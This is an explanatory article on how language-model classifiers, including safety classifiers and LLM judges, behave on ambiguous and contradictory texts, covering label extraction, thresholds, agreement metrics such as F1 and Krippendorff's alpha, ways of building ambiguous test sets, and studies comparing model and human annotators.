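# Robustness of language-model classifiers to ambiguous and contradictory inputs

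## What a language-model classifier is, and what makes an input ambiguous or contradictory

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A language-model classifier does this with a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most texts are easy to label, but some are ambiguous or contradictory. A text is ambiguous if careful people applying the same rule would disagree on its label, and contradictory if it supports two opposite labels at once. Robustness to these inputs is about how classifiers behave on them.

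### How a language model becomes a classifier

A language model produces open-ended text by default, so the builder has to restrict its output to the list of labels. A prompt containing the rules, the labels and the text to classify can be enough. Researchers call the written rules a codebook, and content moderators call them a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts for a policy: instructions on how to answer, definitions of the key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and a few short borderline examples. The model then returns 1 for a violation and 0 for none.

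Builders can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on labelled examples. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to answer "safe" or "unsafe", using three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house experts had labelled. The prompt still includes the guidelines along with the conversation, so an operator can change the categories without retraining. In practice, prompting and fine-tuning overlap a good deal. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard to label content under whatever policy the user supplies (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025).

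The operator then has to get a label out of the model, most simply by reading the text it writes. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, writes a line such as "Safety: Safe". *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic-language models, extracted the label from that line by pattern matching. If the output doesn't fit the pattern, there is no label, and someone has to decide whether to rerun the prompt, drop the item or count it as an error.

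The other way uses the numbers behind the text. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token it could write next. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, take the scores $z$ of the two tokens "safe" and "unsafe" at the start of the answer and turn them into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The classifier returns "unsafe" when this probability reaches a threshold, which the operator sets according to how much risk they will tolerate. Suppose the scores are 1.6 for "safe" and 1.2 for "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is then 0.40, so the classifier flags the message at a threshold of 0.3 and lets it through at 0.5.

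Wang and Li's claim that nobody can tune Qwen3Guard this way seems too strong. They argue that tuning is impossible because the model's answer opens with the word "Safety" and the label comes later. But the Qwen team released the model's weights, so an operator could read the scores at the position where the label appears, though the probabilities there may or may not be any good.

A second threshold can send doubtful cases to a person. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter that refuses a Bangla prompt when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. If the prompt passes that check but no label has a probability above 0.55, it goes to human review. The classifier is a simple statistical model, not a language model, but the policy works for any classifier that produces probabilities.

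People use these classifiers for four main jobs. Researchers use them to annotate texts. For example, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models redo text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, on concepts such as negative campaigning and moral rhetoric. Online platforms use them to moderate content. In fact verification, the classifier receives a claim and some evidence and returns a label such as "supported" or "refuted". AI developers use them as judges to evaluate another system's output or behaviour, so a classifier's mistake leads to a false belief about the system being tested.

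### Four reasons why a text may lack one clear label

A simple classifier might have a single rule: label a message "unsafe" if it encourages or helps someone to physically harm a person, and "safe" otherwise. The four invented messages below are hard for it to classify.

- "Shoot the bride before the guests arrive." The text has several readings. To a photographer it is a scheduling note, and on the other reading it is an instruction to kill.
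- "Eat nothing for two days before the weigh-in." Everyone understands the message. The rule is vague, since it doesn't settle whether a two-day fast counts as physical harm.
- "Take as many of these tablets as you like. Never take more than two, a third can be fatal." The text contradicts itself. One sentence encourages harm and the other warns against it.
- "Give him all of it, same as last night." Information is missing. The message could be about soup or about sleeping pills.

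An ambiguous input is a text to which informed readers applying the same rule can defensibly give different labels, such as the bride message or the fasting message. A contradictory input, such as the tablets message, has one part that supports a label and another that supports the opposite label. In fact verification, a set of evidence whose parts disagree is also contradictory. An insufficient input, such as the soup message, lacks the information needed to choose a label.

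*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity" to cover both terms with several distinct meanings and terms with a single meaning whose boundaries are unclear. Other writers often separate these two problems, and the second is usually called vagueness. The paper's example is "harmful", which has both problems. It could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after one of these meanings is chosen, borderline cases remain, so a longer definition doesn't always settle how an input should be classified.

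*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction but treats the rule and the text together as one instruction. One example asks whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan and answer no, while a Dutch reader may read it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Both answers are in what the paper calls the valid response set, which contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation.

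One way to test whether people disagree about a label because the text is ambiguous is to rewrite the text so that it has only one meaning and see whether the disagreement goes away. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, using pairs of sentences where the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The ambiguities ranged from word meanings to grammar. Nine crowdworkers labelled each pair, then labelled it again with the ambiguity removed. They split five to four on whether "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple", but all nine chose contradiction once the first sentence read "married to each other". Across the dataset, agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so most of the disagreement came from the ambiguous sentences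 and not from the crowdworkers.

Not all disagreement between annotators comes from ambiguity in the input. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. A split vote is therefore evidence, but not proof, that an input is ambiguous.

The four categories also overlap. The bride message could be said to lack information, since a line of context ("the photographer's schedule is attached") would settle it. But readers can list its meanings and give each a label, whereas the soup message has one plain meaning and lacks a fact. A rule can also resolve a contradiction. If the policy states that any encouragement of harm makes a message unsafe, the tablets message is unsafe, and OpenAI advises policy writers to state which rule wins when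 two conflict. Xu and Jurgens point out that the same text can be clear under one task and ambiguous under another; it is easy to say, for example, whether the bride message is about a wedding.

### What robustness can mean

The most familiar meaning of robustness is stability under irrelevant changes. If "Eat nothing for two days" gets the label "safe", then "Don't eat anything for two days" should too, and the original message should keep its label when the prompt lists the labels in reverse order. A label change in such a case is called a flip. The label may also change when the operator reruns the identical prompt, and the rate of these changes is called jitter. It is fair to expect stability on all four messages, and an evaluator can check it without knowing the right label.

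Robustness can also mean expressing uncertainty where people disagree. If ten informed readers split evenly over the fasting message and a classifier assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.98, its output hides a disagreement that the operator would want to know about. It would be better to assign a middling probability, refer the message to human review, or give such cases their own label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses the label "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application, while "unsafe" means harmful in most scenarios and "safe" means safe in most scenarios. Wang and Li object that a third label creates more work for human reviewers, and they prefer an adjustable threshold. They have a point about the extra work, but a probability near 0.5 doesn't show whether the message has two meanings, contradicts itself or lacks a crucial fact. A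 weak model can also produce such a probability for an easy text.

For contradictory and insufficient inputs, robustness can mean choosing a non-directional label, which takes neither side, such as "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". This standard applies only if the list includes such a label. Under forced choice, the classifier must return exactly one label, and none of the labels means "both" or "cannot tell". It would be odd to fault the classifier for not reporting a conflict when it has no way to do so.

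Stability is easy to check, but it doesn't show that a classifier's labels are correct. A program that answers "safe" to everything is perfectly stable. Guerdan and colleagues describe a more realistic example, a guideline that labels a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has exactly one right answer under the guideline, but the results can still mislead if the list is bad. Nakamura and colleagues warn that in research coding, an instruction to code every unclear text as zero may similarly raise agreement among coders while the labels come to match the concept the researcher wanted to measure less closely.

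Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that if every judge model gave the same verdict on a contested term, this might be worse than open disagreement, because the consensus would make one reading look like the only one. That can't be true for every use, since a moderator who has deliberately picked one reading wants it applied uniformly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that models must often choose a single interpretation to be useful. But their argument shows why agreement between models is, by itself, poor evidence that a text was clear.

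### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and Krippendorff's alpha

Suppose 20 of 100 messages are unsafe. A classifier flags 25 messages, of which 15 are unsafe and 10 are safe, so it misses 5 unsafe ones.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. Here that is the 15 correct flags plus the 70 safe messages it left alone, or 85%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are unsafe: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags: 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high:

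$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The program that always answers "safe" gets 80% accuracy on these messages, but its recall and F1 are both 0. Lowering the threshold of a real classifier generally raises its recall and lowers its precision.

Qwen3Guard's results show how much such scores can depend on the handling of disputed texts. The Qwen team scored it in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and in a loose mode, which counts it as safe. For the largest version, on English prompts, F1 on a benchmark called ToxicChat was 68.9 (out of 100) in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another benchmark, Aegis, strict mode scored higher, at 91.4 against 76.0. Each mode treats all disputed texts the same way, and each does badly on benchmarks whose labellers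 judged those texts differently. The reported average of 90.0 over seven benchmarks uses the better mode for each one. If the same mode is used for all seven, the average is about 86 with either mode.

All four measures assume that somebody knows the right labels. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't. It measures how far several annotators, human or machine, agree with each other beyond what chance would produce:

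$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the texts at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values are possible. In a worked example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), two observers label ten items and agree on six, so $D_o$ is 0.4. Of their 20 labels, 14 are of one kind and 6 of the other, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability $D_e = 2 \times 14 \times 6 / (20 \times 19) \approx 0.442$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.4/0.442$, or about 0.095, which is barely better than chance even though the observers agree on 60% of the items.

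The correction lowers alpha most when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators label 100 messages, agree that 90 are safe and 2 are unsafe, and split on the other 8. They agree on 92% of the messages, but alpha is only about 0.29. Human coders showed the same pattern in four of the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated. Fewer than 14% of the labels in those four studies were positive, and the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts with an alpha below 0.45. A single label can also change alpha a lot in such cases. If one annotator in the invented example changed one label, so that the two agreed on a third unsafe message, alpha would rise from 0.29 to about 0.43. This is a good reason to report alpha with a confidence interval (a range that allows for the size of the sample).

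## How ambiguous and contradictory test items are chosen and labelled

To test how a classifier behaves on ambiguous text, an evaluator needs texts already known to be ambiguous, and preferably clear ones for comparison. The usual ways of sorting texts into these two groups give different results. Contradictory texts are easier to get because the evaluator can make them.

### Split votes and what causes them

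The cheapest method is to collect several labels for each text and treat those that annotators disagree on as ambiguous. This works only if they disagree because the text is ambiguous.

If test items are chosen as ambiguous because annotators disagree on them, careless mistakes alone can fill the subset with clear texts. Suppose five annotators label 100 texts, 10 of them ambiguous, and each annotator mislabels a random 5% of the clear ones. About 20 of the 90 clear texts will get at least one wrong label. If any disagreement counts as ambiguity, about two thirds of the "ambiguous" subset will be clear texts, even if it includes all 10 ambiguous ones. Requiring at least two votes on each side reduces the 20 clear texts to about 2, but it also excludes some ambiguous texts. If one reader in five takes the less common reading of a text, five annotators will produce such a split only about a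 quarter of the time.

A finer measure looks at whether the annotators form two camps or merely spread out. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an opposition index for texts that people have rated on a scale, such as 0 for "not offensive", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "offensive". It uses the shares of low, middle and high ratings:

$$\text{index} = 2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

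Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 give an index of 0.8, while 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 give 0.16. With five annotators, a single rating can change the index a lot. If one of the two people who chose 2 in the first set had chosen 0, the first index would have been 0.4.

Even a reliable index wouldn't show why annotators split into two groups. One comment in Zhang and Çöltekin's data received the ratings 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. Its writer objects to men calling their girlfriends insulting names and repeats those names. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some annotators reacted to the words and others to the point of the comment.

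Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, list three causes of disagreement in safety data:

- Operational failure, where annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. Many safety datasets contain a user's message and an AI's reply but have only one label for the two. An annotator who should judge the reply may end up judging the whole exchange.
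- Policy ambiguity, where the rule leaves room for interpretation. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote some.
- Value pluralism, where people understand the rule and hold different views about what is harmful.

The girlfriend comment could be a case of any of these. Two annotators may have skimmed it for bad words, the instructions may not have covered quotation, or two people may think such words do harm wherever they appear. The right response depends on the cause, which can't be determined from a majority vote. Skimming calls for better training, a gap in the instructions calls for a clearer policy, and a disagreement about harm calls for some deliberation about whose views should count.

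The last two causes also overlap. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks for outputs which "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, and making it more precise would mean choosing one group's understanding of those values. For someone building a test set, telling these two causes apart matters less than telling both from carelessness. If informed people can defend different labels, the text belongs in the ambiguous subset, whether they disagree because of the policy's wording or their own values. But if the labels differ only because an annotator was careless, the text has a right answer, and a classifier should get no credit for being uncertain about it.

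Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead train a small model for each annotator that predicts the annotator's labels from a list of 483 concepts that a text may mention, such as ammunition. Comparing two of these models shows which concepts one annotator treats as unsafe and the other doesn't. The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy. The method looks useful for finding gaps in a policy, but it can't find a text with two meanings, such as "Shoot the bride before the guests arrive", which mentions the same concepts on either reading.

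Some evidence suggests that carelessness isn't the main cause of disagreement between raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreement about sentence pairs persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the raters saw. With more ratings, random slips would have shrunk to a small minority. The disagreement that remained could come from raters reading the text differently or applying different standards for the label.

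The rewriting experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to justifying test sets built from split votes, since agreement rose sharply once each sentence had only one meaning. This shows that ambiguity causes disagreement. But the experiment started from sentences that linguists had already judged ambiguous, so it doesn't establish that texts people disagree about are mostly ambiguous, which is what such a test set assumes.

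### Readings written out by linguists

AmbiEnt, the dataset behind that experiment, has 1,645 sentence pairs, and its labels are based on rewrites rather than votes. Annotators could give a pair more than one label, but for each label they had to rewrite the ambiguous sentence so that only that label fitted. Readers can therefore check the reason for every label. About 35% of the pairs have more than one label.

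Liu and colleagues sorted a random 100 of these ambiguous pairs by type:

| Type of ambiguity | Share | Example | Two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic (what the speaker is doing) | 44.8% | "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" | I worry that it was; I'm sorry to tell you that it was |
| Lexical (word meaning) | 20.0% | "John and Anna are married" | Each has a spouse; they are each other's spouse |
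| Syntactic (grammar) | 8.6% | "more interesting seminars" | A greater number of them; seminars of greater interest |
| Scopal (how far "not" reaches) | 7.6% | "has not been banned in many schools" | Many schools allow it; it's false that many ban it |
| Coreference (what a phrase refers to) | 2.9% | "next December" | The coming December; December of next year |
| Figurative | 1.9% | "difficult to believe" | Surprising; doubtful |
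| Other | 14.3% | "half of all Americans" | Exactly half; about half |

Even a careful reader might miss some of these ambiguities, so linguistics students, 37 in all, labelled the pairs rather than ordinary crowdworkers. Two students labelled each pair independently, then one of the paper's authors merged their answers and added any reading that both had missed. The students went through 2,616 machine-written pairs, of which 1,503 were kept. The other 142 pairs came from the authors, textbooks and older datasets.

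Even so, experts only partly agree about which readings exist. When four authors checked the same 50 pairs, their agreement, on a scale like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65 for whether "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second) belonged among the labels, 0.62 for "contradiction" and 0.44 for "neutral" (neither). The low figure for "neutral" isn't very surprising, since they had to judge whether a far-fetched reading was reasonable enough to count.

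Showing the readings to other people is a weaker check than it sounds. Crowdworkers accepted the linguists' readings as possible 96.7% of the time, but they also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which Liu and colleagues made by translating the ambiguous sentence into Yoruba and back. Some decoys were presumably fair paraphrases, so accepting them wasn't always a mistake, but people still seem inclined to accept readings they are shown.

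### Strict and lenient labels

Linguistic readings are of little help where everyone understands the text and the rule is vague. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, dealt with that case by labelling the same items under two standards. Their benchmark, ASSEBench, tests judges on records of AI agents at work. (An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, and a record is a log of what the user asked and what the agent did.)

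Five specialists in language-model safety labelled each record safe or unsafe and flagged those whose safety was objectively unclear. Among the 1,476 records about safety, the team then relabelled the flagged ones twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. Every other record kept its original label under both standards, so the strict and lenient labels can differ only on flagged records.

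In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) use these paired labels to define the ambiguous subset, which they describe as the cases where informed annotators disagree. That description is not quite accurate, because the same team deliberately applied two different rules. Differing labels therefore mean that the verdict depends on how strict the rule is, as with the message about fasting before a weigh-in. If an evaluator gives the judge a policy that spells out the strict standard, much of the ambiguity may disappear. A record with two readings could also easily get the same label under both standards and so count as clear.

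The flag may also cover records that lack information. Luo and colleagues illustrate a blurry boundary of harm with an agent that groups website users by browsing behaviour for marketing. Whether this violates privacy depends on whether the users consented. That makes it an insufficient input in the terms used here, and the best response would be to ask about consent.

### Contradictions made to order

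Builders of contradictory test items can skip most of this, because whoever inserts a contradiction knows it's there. ContraDoc, a set of documents made this way, contains eight types of contradiction. It has 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 consistent ones, according to *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The documents average about 37 sentences, so the classifier has to find one inconsistent sentence in a fairly long text.

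The labels are correct only if the inserted sentence contradicts the rest of the document under every reasonable reading and the "consistent" documents contain no contradictions of their own. The answer key may also be incomplete, because a contradiction usually takes two statements but ContraDoc marks only one sentence. A classifier that points to the other statement would get no credit. Tan and colleagues couldn't find any dataset whose documents have more than one marked sentence, so they used ContraDoc to make ContraDocPaired, which has two marked sentences in each document.

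ContraDoc also poses a slightly different problem from the tablets message, where the classifier has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". In ContraDoc, it has to decide whether a document is inconsistent, and 449 of the documents are.

VitaminC-Mixed is closer to the tablets message because it combines sources that support a claim with sources that refute it. The builder has to assume that the sources deserve equal weight. If one is last year's version of a web page and the other is this year's, a sensible reader would trust the newer one, and "conflicting" would arguably be the wrong label.

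### Letting models choose the items

Using language models to pick out the ambiguous texts, for example by keeping those on which several models disagree, is cheaper than using experts but circular. The models that choose the items resemble the models under test and probably make similar mistakes. An easy text on which they disagree will land in the ambiguous subset, where the evaluator tolerates unstable labels. An ambiguous text that they all label the same way will stay in the clear subset, where their shared label counts as correct. Both errors make the tested models look better than they are.

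A language model wrote most of AmbiEnt's candidate sentence pairs, and a second model discarded any pair unless it gave at least 5% probability to two or more labels. Humans made every final decision about the remaining pairs, but they never saw the ones the second model was confident about, which mildly biases the selection.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied validation by language models in a related field, grammar testing. The BLiMP test is made of sentence pairs, one sentence acceptable and the other not. About 20 crowdworkers had judged each of 348 pairs, and on 19 pairs (5.5%) no more than half of them chose the sentence that the test counts as correct. Tang and Qu then asked three language models to make the same choice and took a majority vote. This panel flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, about 6. It caught 11%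 of those 19 pairs, compared with 47% for a single human.

A different measure is how often the panel agreed with the human majority. It did so on 94.9% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five humans did. But the human majority backs about 94% of the labels, so accepting every label would score about as well.

The pairs that the models flagged weren't random either. Tang and Qu also had Gemini 3.8 Flash rate each sentence separately, which flagged many more pairs. On the flagged pairs whose labels humans supported, ten small open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower than on the pairs that Gemini accepted (this figure combines BLiMP with a larger test in Quebec French). Deleting every pair Gemini flagged raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference.

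Part of the gap is due to ordinary difficulty. Pairs flagged by a single human were also harder for the models by 13.7 points, and pairs flagged by a majority of three humans by 21.7 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed under any filter. Grammar tests also differ from safety judging, and a pair that the crowd rejected may reflect a difference in dialect rather than a mistake. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to let models decide which items are ambiguous, at least when the aim is an absolute score. Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by using only human labels to select their ambiguous subset.

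### Whether ambiguity depends on the model

Some researchers think ambiguity should be defined partly by the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. The paper defines a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model has learned. For a model that has learned only about the 2016 film, the question has one answer, so the model can hardly ask the user which film they mean.

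To estimate what a model knows, they repeatedly ask it for all plausible answers, have it write a more specific question for each one ("Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?"), and then ask it that question several times. An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again. In their tests, larger models generally knew more of the valid answers, though even the strongest fell well short of knowing them all.

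Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Is Not Ambiguity*, object that a definition tied to a model changes whenever the model does. They would call a question ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" qualifies, because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" doesn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. By this standard, 206 questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous in one well-known dataset are not. Text classification items could be wrongly flagged in the same way if the labels can overlap, since two annotators who label a message "threat" and "harassment" may both be right.

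Lee and colleagues' approach seems better for building a test set. Only some readers would recognise the "Cheesehead" remark as a slur. Under a model-dependent definition, the remark would count as clear for a classifier that has not learned the slur, so it would drop out of that classifier's ambiguous subset. Two classifiers would also be tested on different items. But Tang and colleagues are mainly interested in when a given model should answer, ask or abstain, which does depend on what the model has learned. Their definition could also help explain failures, since a classifier that misses a reading needs a different remedy from one that detects both readings but outputs only one.

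### Adding more ambiguous items than chance would give

Once the items have labels, the evaluator has to choose how many of each kind to test. Weng and colleagues estimate that about 10% of ASSEBench's safety records are ambiguous. A random sample of 300 would then contain about 30 ambiguous items, and changing one label would move any rate on that subset by more than 3 percentage points. They instead drew 150 clear and 150 ambiguous items, a deliberate oversampling called enrichment, so changing one label moves a rate on the ambiguous subset by less than 1 point.

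A sample split evenly between clear and ambiguous items no longer has the same mix as the data it came from. Suppose a judge changes its label on 4% of clear items and 20% of ambiguous ones. It would change 12% of its labels on the balanced sample, but 5.6% on the full set of records if 10% of those are ambiguous. An evaluator who knows the natural shares can correct for this by weighting the two halves to match them.

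The 10% figure for the share of ambiguous records in ASSEBench is probably too low. Ten percent of the benchmark's 1,476 records is 148, but Weng and colleagues sampled 150 ambiguous ones. Scores reported by Luo and colleagues suggest that the share is higher still. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched 68.0% of the strict labels and 82.6% of the lenient ones. If it gave the same verdicts both times, the two sets of labels must differ on at least about 14.6% of the records.

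The benchmark isn't a sample of ordinary traffic. When Luo and colleagues cut a larger pool of records to 1,476, they kept the flagged ones first because they wanted borderline cases. The pool itself came from older safety and security tests, many of which were designed to provoke bad behaviour. A company whose agents mostly book meetings might see far fewer ambiguous records, and it would have to label a random sample of its own logs to find out.

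## How classifiers behave on ambiguous text

Language-model classifiers agree less often with people, and with each other, on ambiguous texts than on clear ones. Researchers dispute the reason. These texts may have no single right label, so any two careful readers might differ over them, or the models may be unreliable on hard cases.

### Texts that divide people also divide models

The most detailed evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues. From each of their 14 political science studies, they picked one concept, such as gun control, and 100 random texts. Models and human coders then judged whether the concept was present in each text. The 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The three human coders were the paper's authors, all PhD students. They used the same codebooks as the models and didn't discuss difficult cases.

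To separate clear texts from ambiguous ones, the researchers set aside one of the three coders and counted a text as clear if the other two agreed on its label and as ambiguous if they didn't. They then measured how often each model gave the same label as the coder they had set aside. They repeated this for each coder and averaged the results. In each round, the labels used to score the models were therefore separate from those used to sort the texts.

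In the seven tasks where the coders agreed most (alpha above 0.4), the models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other seven tasks, they matched the coder on about 81% of the clear texts and 65% of the ambiguous ones.

A fourth human might do no better than an agreement of 0.66. There are only two labels, so when two coders disagree, the third has to agree with one of them, and the 0.66 is how often the models matched a two-to-one majority. Suppose 78% of informed readers would give a text the same label. If three of them split two to one, the majority chose that label with probability 0.78, and a fourth reader would choose it with the same probability. The fourth reader would then agree with the majority with probability $0.78^2 + 0.22^2$, which is about 0.66.

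The "clear" scores are also a little too low, because a text counts as clear whenever the two remaining coders agree, even if the coder set aside disagreed with them. After a rough correction based on the agreement rates that Nakamura and colleagues report for each task, the models matched the coders on unanimously labelled texts about 93% of the time in the more reliable tasks and 90% in the less reliable ones. The two groups of tasks differ mainly in how many texts the coders disputed, about 19% in the more reliable group and 37% in the less reliable one. The coders split on only 2 out of 100 texts for negative campaigning and on 70 out of 100 for emotive rhetoric.

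To measure disagreement among the models, Nakamura and colleagues used Gini impurity:

$$\text{Gini} = 2p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the 13 models that label the concept as present. The result is the chance that two of the models' labels, drawn at random with replacement, differ. It is 0 if all 13 models agree, 0.14 for a 12-to-1 vote, 0.26 for an 11-to-2 vote, and almost 0.5 for a 7-to-6 vote.

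In the more reliable tasks, average Gini impurity rose from 0.075 on texts where the three coders agreed to 0.250 on texts where they disagreed. In the less reliable tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. Most models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on the texts where the coders disagreed, so an evaluator should expect labels to flip more often on such texts.

Still, a Gini impurity of 0.250 is only about what an 11-to-2 vote gives, while three coders who split two to one have an impurity of 0.44. Part of that gap exists because these texts were selected for having split the coders. But the gap also means that models often agree with each other on texts that people dispute, so a near-unanimous vote among models does not guarantee that a text is clear.

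The coders weren't specialists in most of the 14 topics, so they may have disagreed because they lacked expertise. To check this, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists who work on the subjects of two of the tasks, climate security and fiscal policy. These experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on the texts where the models agreed least. Each figure is based on only 20 texts, but the drop is large and hard to attribute to a lack of expertise.

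### Why agreement turned negative in another study

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) report an apparently much worse failure in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*. They had three crowdworkers say whether each of 1,000 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* was political, then compared the majority answer with the labels of 22 language models, all from mid-2025 or earlier. On 800 "confident" arguments, the median alpha between a model and the human majority was 0.424. On 200 "ambiguous" ones, they describe the agreement as consistently negative, which means worse than chance.

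The two studies define "ambiguous" in opposite ways, and this probably explains most of the contrast.

| | Nakamura and colleagues | Robinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is a given concept present in the text? | Is the argument political? |
| A text is ambiguous if | two human coders disagree | the models' answers split about evenly |
| Human labels | three PhD students | three crowdworkers per argument |
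| Share of labels that match, clear texts | 0.89 and 0.81 | about 0.71 |
| Share of labels that match, ambiguous texts | 0.66 and 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.57 |

(The last column gives the scores of the ten best models and three combinations of models.)

Robinson and colleagues ran the models five times on every argument. A model could place the argument on a left–right scale or answer "NA" if it had no political content. The ambiguous arguments are those for which 12 of the models together answered "NA" between 45% and 55% of the time. Since about half of the answers on each of these arguments were "NA", about half had to match the crowdworkers' judgment of whether it was political, whatever that judgment was. The low accuracy therefore results from how the arguments were selected, and it can't show how well models handle texts that people find ambiguous.

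A negative alpha can come from giving every argument the same label, rather than from systematically contradicting people. The combination of all 22 models matched the human majority on 44.5% of the 200 ambiguous arguments, and its other scores imply that it gave all of them the same label. This works out to an alpha of about −0.38, because the disagreement expected by chance is lower when one label dominates. GPT-4o did distinguish between the arguments and matched the majority on 57%, which works out to an alpha of about +0.14, so "consistently negative" doesn't seem to hold for every model.

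The studies conflict on whether texts that divide models also divide people. Nakamura and colleagues' experts disagreed far more on the texts that divided the models. The crowdworkers disagreed only slightly more on such texts, with an alpha of 0.259 on the ambiguous arguments and 0.317 on the confident ones.

One possible explanation is that crowdworkers make so many mistakes on all texts that the extra disagreement caused by ambiguity is hard to see. Nakamura and colleagues also hired 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with each other relatively little even on the texts that everyone else found easy. Their agreement didn't fall nearly as much on the contested texts as the experts' did.

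The models in the *Question Time* study also had a slightly different task from the people, who only had to say whether an argument was political. Some smaller models seemed unable to answer "NA" and assigned a political position even to remarks such as "I agree". Disagreement among the models could therefore mean that some had trouble with the answer format.

### Whether models can recognise ambiguity

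A classifier that recognised ambiguous texts could send them to a person. The simplest way to test whether a model can recognise them is to ask it. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,529 sentences, which they made by altering 40 ambiguous ones. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person may have the telescope. The sentence stays ambiguous if "binoculars" replaces "telescope", but "book" leaves only one sensible reading, because a book is not something people use to see.

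In one study, four models judged whether each sentence in a test set was ambiguous, using eight different prompts. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53% on ambiguities of grammar and from 27% to 49% on ambiguities of word meaning. A program that always answered "no" would score 56% on the whole set, since only 671 of the sentences are ambiguous. The models scored poorly partly because they tended to answer "yes". Gemma, a small Google model, had the best score on grammar, but it answered "yes" to almost everything, and always answering "yes" would score about 50% on that part of the test because about half of its sentences are ambiguous.

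Karamolegkou and colleagues then looked inside two of the models with linear probes. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a small separate classifier that reads one of these lists, $h$, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{ambiguous}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

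Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labeled sentences, then test the probe on other sentences. If the probe does well on those, the numbers contain information that separates the two groups, but the model may not use this information when it answers.

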